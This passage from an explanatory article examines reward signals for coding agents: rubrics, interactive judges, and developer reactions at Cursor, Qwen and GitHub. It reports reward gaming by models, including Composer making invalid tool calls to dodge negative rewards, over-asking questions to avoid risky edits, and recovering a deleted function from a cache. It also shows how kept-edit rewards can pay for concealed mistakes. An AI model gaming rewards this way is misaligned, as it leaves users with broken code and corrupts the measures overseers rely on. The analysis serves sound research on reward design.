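| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 22.7 | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 24.6 | 19.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |

The extra blockers alone would lower scores and widen the gap between models. Suppose a strong model meets each blocker 95% of the time and a weaker one 90% of the time, independently. With seven blockers, the strong model meets all of them in 70% of attempts and the weaker one in 48%. With ten blockers (43% more), those figures fall to 60% and 35%. The weaker model loses more than a quarter of its passes and the stronger one about a seventh, although neither has become worse at meeting any single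 blocker.

Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if a prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. This can conflict with the demand for restraint, because another maintainer might want the second fix in a separate pull request. A rubric establishes which approach is right for one project, but a model trained on many rubrics would have to learn when each approach applies.

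The maintainers' written standards also differ from what their projects have merged. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the original pull request, up from 60% in the first version. Some of the changes fix subtle errors that Cognition found during its audits, including a security vulnerability in one project's code. A model that reproduced the merged human patch might therefore fail.

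### Rubrics written by an agent

At 40 hours per task, maintainers would need more than 32 million hours to write rubrics for all the tasks in SWE-Universe. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write rubrics instead. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, explored the codebase and listed criteria for judging a patch, usually more than 20. The criteria covered whether the patch does what the issue asks, changes only what it needs to, avoids cheating and careless edits, and should work when run. Each criterion had a weight from 1 ("nice to have") to 3 ("must have").

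GPT-5 then read each patch and marked every criterion met or not met, without running any code. The score is the same weighted fraction as in FrontierCode, without blockers. If a rubric has 20 criteria with an average weight of 2, a patch that fails one "must have" and meets everything else scores 37 / 40, or 0.93. The original human patches averaged only 0.82, so a patch with a fatal flaw can easily outscore a good human fix.

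To test the rubrics, Raghavendra and colleagues had two models make 16 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each method then picked one attempt per task, and the table shows how often that attempt passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

| Way of choosing an attempt | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
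| Similarity to an agent's own patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| A language model's direct judgment | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agent-written rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubrics closed more than half the gap between random and perfect selection. Each rubric cost about $0.25 to write, and grading a patch cost about $0.003. At that rate, writing rubrics for all of SWE-Universe would cost roughly $200,000. In another experiment, combining the rubrics with agent-written tests worked better than using either alone.

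But this comparison measures how well rubrics predict test results, so it doesn't count problems that rubrics catch and tests miss. To find such problems, the researchers examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful objections, such as a missed root cause or an unhandled case. In one example, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed while saving a figure because one function received no renderer, the object that draws the figure. The patch returned an empty box whenever the renderer was missing, which stopped the crash without fixing its cause.

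GPT-5 classified the other 46% as unhelpful, often because they were redundant or required a particular solution. No maintainer checked these classifications, and GPT-5 had also graded the patches. If the split is about right, a reward based on these rubrics would often penalize good code.

Reading the codebase helps an agent write a precise rubric, but it can also make the rubric too narrow. Without access to the code, the agent wrote criteria such as changing the right part of a parser without touching unrelated operators, while with access it required a method named `visit_Compare` in a particular class. Graders can apply the second criterion more consistently, but it rules out a valid fix made elsewhere, just like a test that requires an unstated function name. Human patches often lost points for this reason. Even so, rubrics based on the codebase were better for selecting patches, by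 4.0 points for one model and 1.4 for the other.

Raghavendra and colleagues used the rubrics only to choose among finished patches. They left training to future work and named reward hacking as one of its difficulties.

### Judges that read web pages and judges that use them

The Qwen Team used rubric scores to train models to build web pages. Its first judges were static, meaning they used a checklist to grade a page from screenshots and source code. When the team had two such judge models rank eight models on 671 tasks, the rankings closely matched those from human ratings, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.91.

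The same judges were much worse at comparing individual pages. In 15,698 comparisons, they agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, though ties may explain part of this. The judge that ranked models better was worse at these comparisons. Errors on single pages can average out when a judge ranks models over hundreds of tasks, but training with GRPO depends on comparing individual attempts at the same task.

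In training, the static judges gave higher scores to longer code, so models learned to write more and more CSS, which controls a page's appearance, and JavaScript, which makes it interactive. The judge's standard instructions may explain this. They state that dynamic behavior can be verified only from the code, so code that seems to implement a drop-down menu counts as evidence that the menu works. A stricter version warned the judge not to accept the mere presence of code, but the judge still had to guess whether the menu worked because it couldn't click on it.

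The team therefore built an interactive judge that operates the page. A planning model reads the checklist and a description of the page, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records what happens. A judge model grades the recording and the source code against the checklist.

Planning every action in advance takes less computation than having an agent decide after each step, and it prevents one bad decision from leading to others. But the plan can't adapt, so if an unexpected window covers the page after the second click, the remaining actions may fail even though the features work.

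With the interactive judge as the reward, the model's output stayed stable in length and its test scores were higher than with either of two static judges. The stable length is the more convincing result, because test scores depend on who does the grading. Extra code no longer raised the reward unless it changed what happened in the browser. But the judge still reads the source code, so padding may still influence it.

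The team also used the interactive judge to pick the best of four pages for each task, then trained a Qwen-Plus model to imitate the chosen pages. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The team reports no equivalent run with a static judge, so some of this gain may come simply from training on selected examples.

Running the code also helped when the Qwen Team had an agent grade entire programs written from a specification. At first, the agent often just read the code and approved programs that didn't work. The team rewrote its instructions several times, telling it to run tests, try the whole program and not change the code. The share of tasks on which it picked the program with the best test results rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. When the team added more rules and prohibited commands, the share fell to 59.6%. A maintainer who tries to write down every objection may also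 make the grading worse, at least with a judge that follows long instructions poorly.

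## Developers' reactions in daily use as a reward

A rubric covers only what its author thought to write down. Developers who use a coding assistant at work also judge its code, unprompted, whenever they keep it, undo it or complain about it. Cursor, the Qwen Team and GitHub have all used such reactions to train models or to choose between them. Their published results are their own measurements of their own products.

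Cursor has described its methods in the most detail. SpaceX has since bought the company, completing the purchase in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). A month earlier, SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Cursor's editor is now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

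### Guessing what users will like

Before a model has users, its developer has to guess what they will like. Cursor built its guesses for Composer 2 into extra reward terms for style, communication and tool use. For example, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the model loses reward if it writes a to-do list and leaves items unfinished.

Cursor also penalizes effort, so that the model answers easy requests quickly. The penalty is

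$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ measures effort as a weighted total of the tokens in the model's reasoning, tool calls and final message, the tokens that tools return, and the number of tool calls and turns. The constants $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, for example, the first three units of effort add 2 to the penalty, but three more units after the first 80 add only 0.33. Cursor chose this shape because people notice extra effort more on an easy task than on one that takes hundreds of tool calls. Under the penalty, the model learned to make several tool calls at once.

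The penalty may also discourage thoroughness. Searching a codebase for an existing helper function increases $x$, but the model isn't rewarded for reducing code duplication unless another part of the reward measures it.

If the penalty is higher for reasoning than for the text of an edit, it might explain why Composer 2 began to write its reasoning into code comments. Cursor doesn't give a cause and hasn't published the weights. Long comments don't affect whether a program passes its tests, so a test reward alone would not have corrected the habit.

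A single reward at the end of a rollout is an imprecise way to correct a habit like this. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that a rollout can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that one style violation or confusing explanation hardly affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore added feedback at the point where the fault occurred. The training system inserts a short hint just before the faulty message and records the model's next-token probabilities with the hint in place. It then trains the model to move toward those probabilities without the hint, for that message only.

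In Cursor's example, a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, and the hint lists the available tools. For the emoji function in METR's 2025 study, a hint could have pointed to the helper that the agent ignored. But a person or program has to recognize the fault first, so this method makes practitioner judgment more precise without replacing it.

### A new version every five hours

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how Cursor trains Composer on the reactions of real users. They say Cursor does this because a training system can simulate a developer's computer quite accurately, but not the developer.

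Cursor's software records how users react to the current version of the model and converts their reactions into rewards. The training system adjusts the model's weights, then runs the new version through Cursor's evaluations to check for serious regressions. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting reactions to it. Each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens from user interactions.

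Because the cycle is short, users react to the version in training or to one almost identical to it. Training on reactions to an older version would be harder and would increase the risk of reinforcing a behavior too strongly.

Even with fresh data, Jackson and colleagues find the reward noisy and need large batches to make progress. One likely reason is that a developer usually sees only one response to each request, whereas GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. Without other attempts to compare, a developer's angry reply could mean either that the response was bad or that the request was impossible.

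Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5, the predecessor of Composer 2, with an A/B test, which compares results between users given different versions. The rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

These changes are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no baselines or margins of error. They don't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If users originally complained 20% of the time, a relative drop of 3.13% would leave 19.4%, while a drop of 3.13 points would leave 16.9%. Some of the drop in complaints may have come from the shorter delay rather than better code.

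### Ways to avoid a bad reaction

Training on reactions reinforced two ways for Cursor's model, Composer, to avoid negative rewards. The first arose because Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts then never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

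The second was harder to spot because it resembled good behavior. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so a response with no edits carried no risk. Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit seemed risky. Suppose a kept edit scores +1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept then scores −0.2 on average, so the model does better by asking a question. Developers do want questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged the model from asking too many. Cursor noticed that edits were becoming rarer and changed the reward to stabilize their rate.

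This kind of avoidance can also make the published measure look better. Suppose the model edits code for all of 100 requests, and users keep 90% of the 80 easy edits and 40% of the 20 risky ones, or 80 edits in total. If the model asks a question in place of every risky edit, users keep 72 of 80 edits. The share they keep rises from 80% to 90%, but they get eight fewer useful edits. A rise in that share is therefore convincing only if the number of edits holds steady.

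Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is riskier for the model in real use than in simulated training, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Cursor saw such cheating with Composer 2.5. On a task that asked it to rebuild a deleted feature, the model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache. Real users who want working software will complain if a shortcut leaves them without it. This makes real use better at discouraging cheating, but only when users notice the failure.

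### What senior engineers complained about

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team used conversations with senior engineers rather than edits. The 125,528 conversations contain 535,737 labeled exchanges, including about 82,000 complaints and 14,000 approvals.

The language model that labeled the reactions also gave one reason for each complaint:

| Reason | Share of complaints | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
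| Execution error | 56.6% | The code crashed when the user ran it |
| Misunderstanding | 21.1% | The assistant changed the wrong button |
| Omission | 8.9% | The result left out a required time window |
| Overaction | 6.3% | The assistant changed colors without being asked |
| Inefficiency | 4.9% | An installation ran for half an hour with no response |
| Communication | 2.1% | The user couldn't easily copy the output |

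More than half of the complaints were therefore about code that didn't work, which tests could often have caught. The list has no category for style, readability or maintainability, so this share doesn't show that experienced developers care much less about style than METR's maintainers did. When a complaint had several causes, the labeling model also had to pick the one highest on the list, so a message about a crash and a badly named function counted only as an execution error.

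Some of the published examples are complaints about maintainability that were given another label. One engineer objected to a fix that listed software packages one by one, because the list would keep growing, and the labeling model labeled this "inefficiency". Another asked why the assistant had ignored a method written for the purpose, and the model labeled that "overaction". The data show that engineers complain mostly about broken code, but they can't show how often engineers object to how code is designed.

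Engineers in the middle of a task also have different concerns from maintainers. They see the error message immediately, while a maintainer reviewing a pull request is deciding whether to maintain the code for years. The dataset is more useful for judging whether an assistant stayed within the scope of a request. Only 6.3% of the complaints are about overaction, but that is still about 5,000 examples of an assistant doing more than it was asked to do.

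The approvals are less informative about code than they appear, because in at least four of the eight published examples the developer approves a plan before the assistant has written the code.

### Fair and unfair feedback

A separate label records whether the user's reaction was fair. In one example, a user scolds the assistant for failing to read a file that another program had locked. The team's guidelines recommend giving this kind of unfair reaction less weight or discarding it. In another example, a user approves a function after glancing at its first line, although the function calls itself forever. The guidelines rule out using such an approval as a positive example.

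The labeling model judged only about 0.8% of the complaints unfair, which may be too low. The model read the conversation with the tool calls reduced to summaries, and it interpreted the messages without running the code. It could recognize an obviously unreasonable complaint, but it would often have had to take the engineer's word that something was broken. The problem is worse for approvals, because a bug the engineer missed may not appear in the conversation at all.

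### Learning from complaints

The Qwen Team decided against training a reward model on this feedback, arguing that a fixed reward model would miss much of what users wanted and that a stronger coding model would learn to exploit those gaps. Instead, the team trained directly on the recorded conversations and compared three methods.

The simplest method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate every response, whatever the user's reaction. The second method also imitates every response but weights approved ones at 1.2, neutral ones at 1.0 and criticized ones at 0.8. Weighting can make the model copy a bad response less strongly, but it can't teach the model to avoid it.

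The third method, Span-KTO, can. It adapts KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need pairs. For each response $S$, it compares the probability that the model in training gives to every token $y_t$ with the probability from a frozen copy of the original model:

$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)}$$

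If the new model makes each token in a 1,000-token response about 10% more likely, $r$ is roughly 100. The method then compares $r$ with a running average $z$ over recent responses. With equal weights for praise and criticism, as in the team's best version, the loss is

$$\ell(S) = \begin{cases} -\sigma(\beta(r - z)) & \text{if the user approved} \\ -\sigma(-\beta(r - z)) & \text{if the user complained} \end{cases}$$

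where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ and $\beta$ controls how strongly the model reacts. With the team's value of $\beta = 0.01$, a criticized response with $r - z = 100$ has a loss of −0.27. Reducing $r - z$ to −100 lowers the loss to −0.73, so training makes that response less likely. The curve flattens at both ends, which weakens the push once a response is far from the average. The model still learns to imitate neutral responses in the ordinary way.

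By the team's own measurements, Span-KTO did better than plain imitation on all five benchmarks. The score rose from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.8% to 28.1% on Aone-bench, the company's internal software engineering benchmark. The larger gain on Aone-bench may partly reflect the benchmark's similarity to the engineers' daily work. The weighted version improved the SWE-bench Verified score by only one point.

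The size of the gain depends on $\beta$. Halving it lowered the SWE-bench Verified score from 59.8% to 57.6%, and doubling it lowered the score to 56.4%. The team also reports the best checkpoint (saved version) for each method. Picking settings and checkpoints by benchmark score tends to exaggerate an improvement, but all three values of $\beta$ beat plain imitation on this benchmark.

Criticized responses were useful for training. When the team set their weight to zero in the weighted method, the average score on three versions of SWE-bench fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. An engineer may reject a response for one mistake even though the assistant found the right files and understood most of the code, and discarding the response loses that correct work. A complaint about a whole response, like a single reward for a whole rollout, doesn't identify the faulty step.

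The team also had an AI agent score the models' behavior. On unsolved tasks, Span-KTO improved the efficiency score by 34.5% and the communication score by 26.5%. On solved tasks, no score improved by more than 6.8%. Training on the engineers' reactions therefore seems to have improved how the model behaves when it fails, as well as helping it solve more problems. None of the five benchmarks measures whether the code became easier to maintain.

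### Suggestions that developers accept

Code completion gives a company far more reactions than a chat with an agent, because a programmer may accept or ignore a suggestion every few seconds. Counting acceptances isn't enough, though, because some suggestions, such as a closing bracket, are easy to accept but save little work. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company optimized the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate and later realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions.

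GitHub therefore added a measure of how many accepted characters remain in the code. Suppose users accept 40 of one model's 100 suggestions, each 10 characters long, and keep all of the text. They accept 25 of another model's 100 suggestions, each 60 characters long, but later delete a fifth of the text. The first model has the higher acceptance rate, but the second leaves 1,200 characters in the code compared with 400. In GitHub's own tests, its new model increased accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

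These reactions helped GitHub choose which model to release, but the reinforcement learning used rewards for quality, relevance and helpfulness, including valid syntax, adherence to the project's style and use of modern programming interfaces. An early version began to write long completions with too many comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary commentary.

GitHub doesn't say which part of the reward caused the drift. But a reward for retained characters would have a similar weakness, since a harmless comment adds characters and developers have little reason to delete it. Composer's comments, the Qwen Team's bloated web pages and these completions all show the need to check that extra text is useful.

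GitHub published A/B test results for three releases of next edit suggestions, which predict a programmer's next change to existing code. The last column below is calculated from the first two, assuming that the changes are relative and that the acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that users accept.

| Release in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate of hiding suggestions | Total accepted |
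| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +29.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% |

The acceptance rate rose most in November, but users probably accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total. That may still be an improvement, because they were also interrupted a quarter less often. In May, GitHub had made the model suggest code less often after users complained about too many suggestions. Other users wanted more suggestions, and GitHub concluded that no preference was universal. A reward that averages over all users leads to a compromise that may suit neither group. GitHub and Cursor are exploring models that adapt to particular developers or organizations.

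GitHub first tried to train this model on pull requests, and it did worse than an ordinary language model. Pull requests show the finished change but not the abandoned attempts or the moments when a programmer would want no suggestion. Developers judge code more carefully when deciding whether to merge it than when accepting a suggestion, but a merge decision leaves out much of what makes an assistant pleasant to use.

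### What a kept edit measures

A developer may keep an edit for reasons that have little to do with its quality. The function that removes duplicate customer numbers shows how different the reasons can be:

| Version | What the developer does | What the reaction reflects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-line dictionary | Checks the result and keeps it | Correctness |
| One-line dictionary | Replaces it with a more familiar loop | Taste |
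| Nested loops | Keeps them because they work and rewriting takes time | Convenience |
| Set | Keeps it without noticing the lost order | Inattention |

A reward for kept edits would credit the first, third and fourth cases equally and penalize the second, although the second case has the best code of the three versions.

A simple model shows how much inattention matters. Let $p$ be the share of edits that are correct, $a$ the chance that a developer keeps a correct edit, and $u$ the chance that they keep a wrong one. The share of edits they keep is

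$$K = pa + (1 - p)u$$

Suppose 70% of edits are correct, and developers keep 95% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. They keep 84.5% of all edits, and about a fifth of the edits they keep are wrong.

Training can increase $K$ by making more edits correct or by making wrong edits harder to notice. With these numbers, $K$ rises by 0.35 points for each percentage point added to the share of correct edits, and by 0.30 for each point added to the chance that a wrong edit is kept, so hiding mistakes is rewarded almost as much as avoiding them. A 2.28-point rise in $K$ could mean that the share of correct edits rose from 70% to 76.5%, or that the share of wrong edits that were kept rose from 60% to 67.6%.

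Cursor's result doesn't show which of these happened. In Wen and colleagues' study, students approved more wrong programs from a model after it was trained on simple checks, so the second possibility is serious. Cursor's evaluations before each release provide some protection, because a model that only hid its mistakes better wouldn't score higher on a thorough test suite.

Convenience probably matters a lot too. In the projects that He and colleagues studied, static analysis warnings and complexity rose after developers adopted Cursor and stayed high for months. These developers were evidently willing to keep much code that an analyzer would flag. Some of the warnings may have been trivial, but a reward for kept edits would have counted all of that code as a success.

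### Reactions that come later

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A revert or bug fix two weeks later would reveal mistakes that the developer missed at first. Suppose that after two weeks only 30% of the wrong edits survive, along with 85% of the correct ones, since some good code also changes for other reasons. The share of wrong edits among the survivors falls from 21% to 13%. One more percentage point of correct edits now adds 0.55 points to $K$, while one more point of survival for wrong edits still adds 0.30. With the delay, each point of improvement in correctness therefore earns nearly twice as much reward as a point gained by concealing mistakes.

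On a five-hour cycle, Cursor could release up to 67 new versions during a two-week delay, so the reward would be for code from a model it had already replaced. Cursor could instead keep the fast reward for training and use the later reactions to check it. If edits from newer versions survived the first hour more often but the first month less often, the fast reward would be favoring the wrong edits.

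Later reactions are also harder to trace to their cause. In the Qwen Team's data, each label applies to the response just before the user's message. If an engineer discovers in the fifth round that the assistant introduced a bug in the first, the complaint counts against the fourth response. Over weeks, other people and agents may edit the same lines, and a team may delete good code because it has dropped the feature.

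Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge a complete result rather than a single edit. Clearer feedback is plausible on whether the result works, but less so on how the code is written, since a developer who returns after several hours to a change across thirty files may test the feature and never read most of the code.

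Even a reliable record of which code lasts would be a poor measure of maintainability. Developers may leave a tangled function alone for years because they are afraid to touch it, and rework a clear one as soon as their needs change. Rewarding code for lasting would then favor the tangled function.
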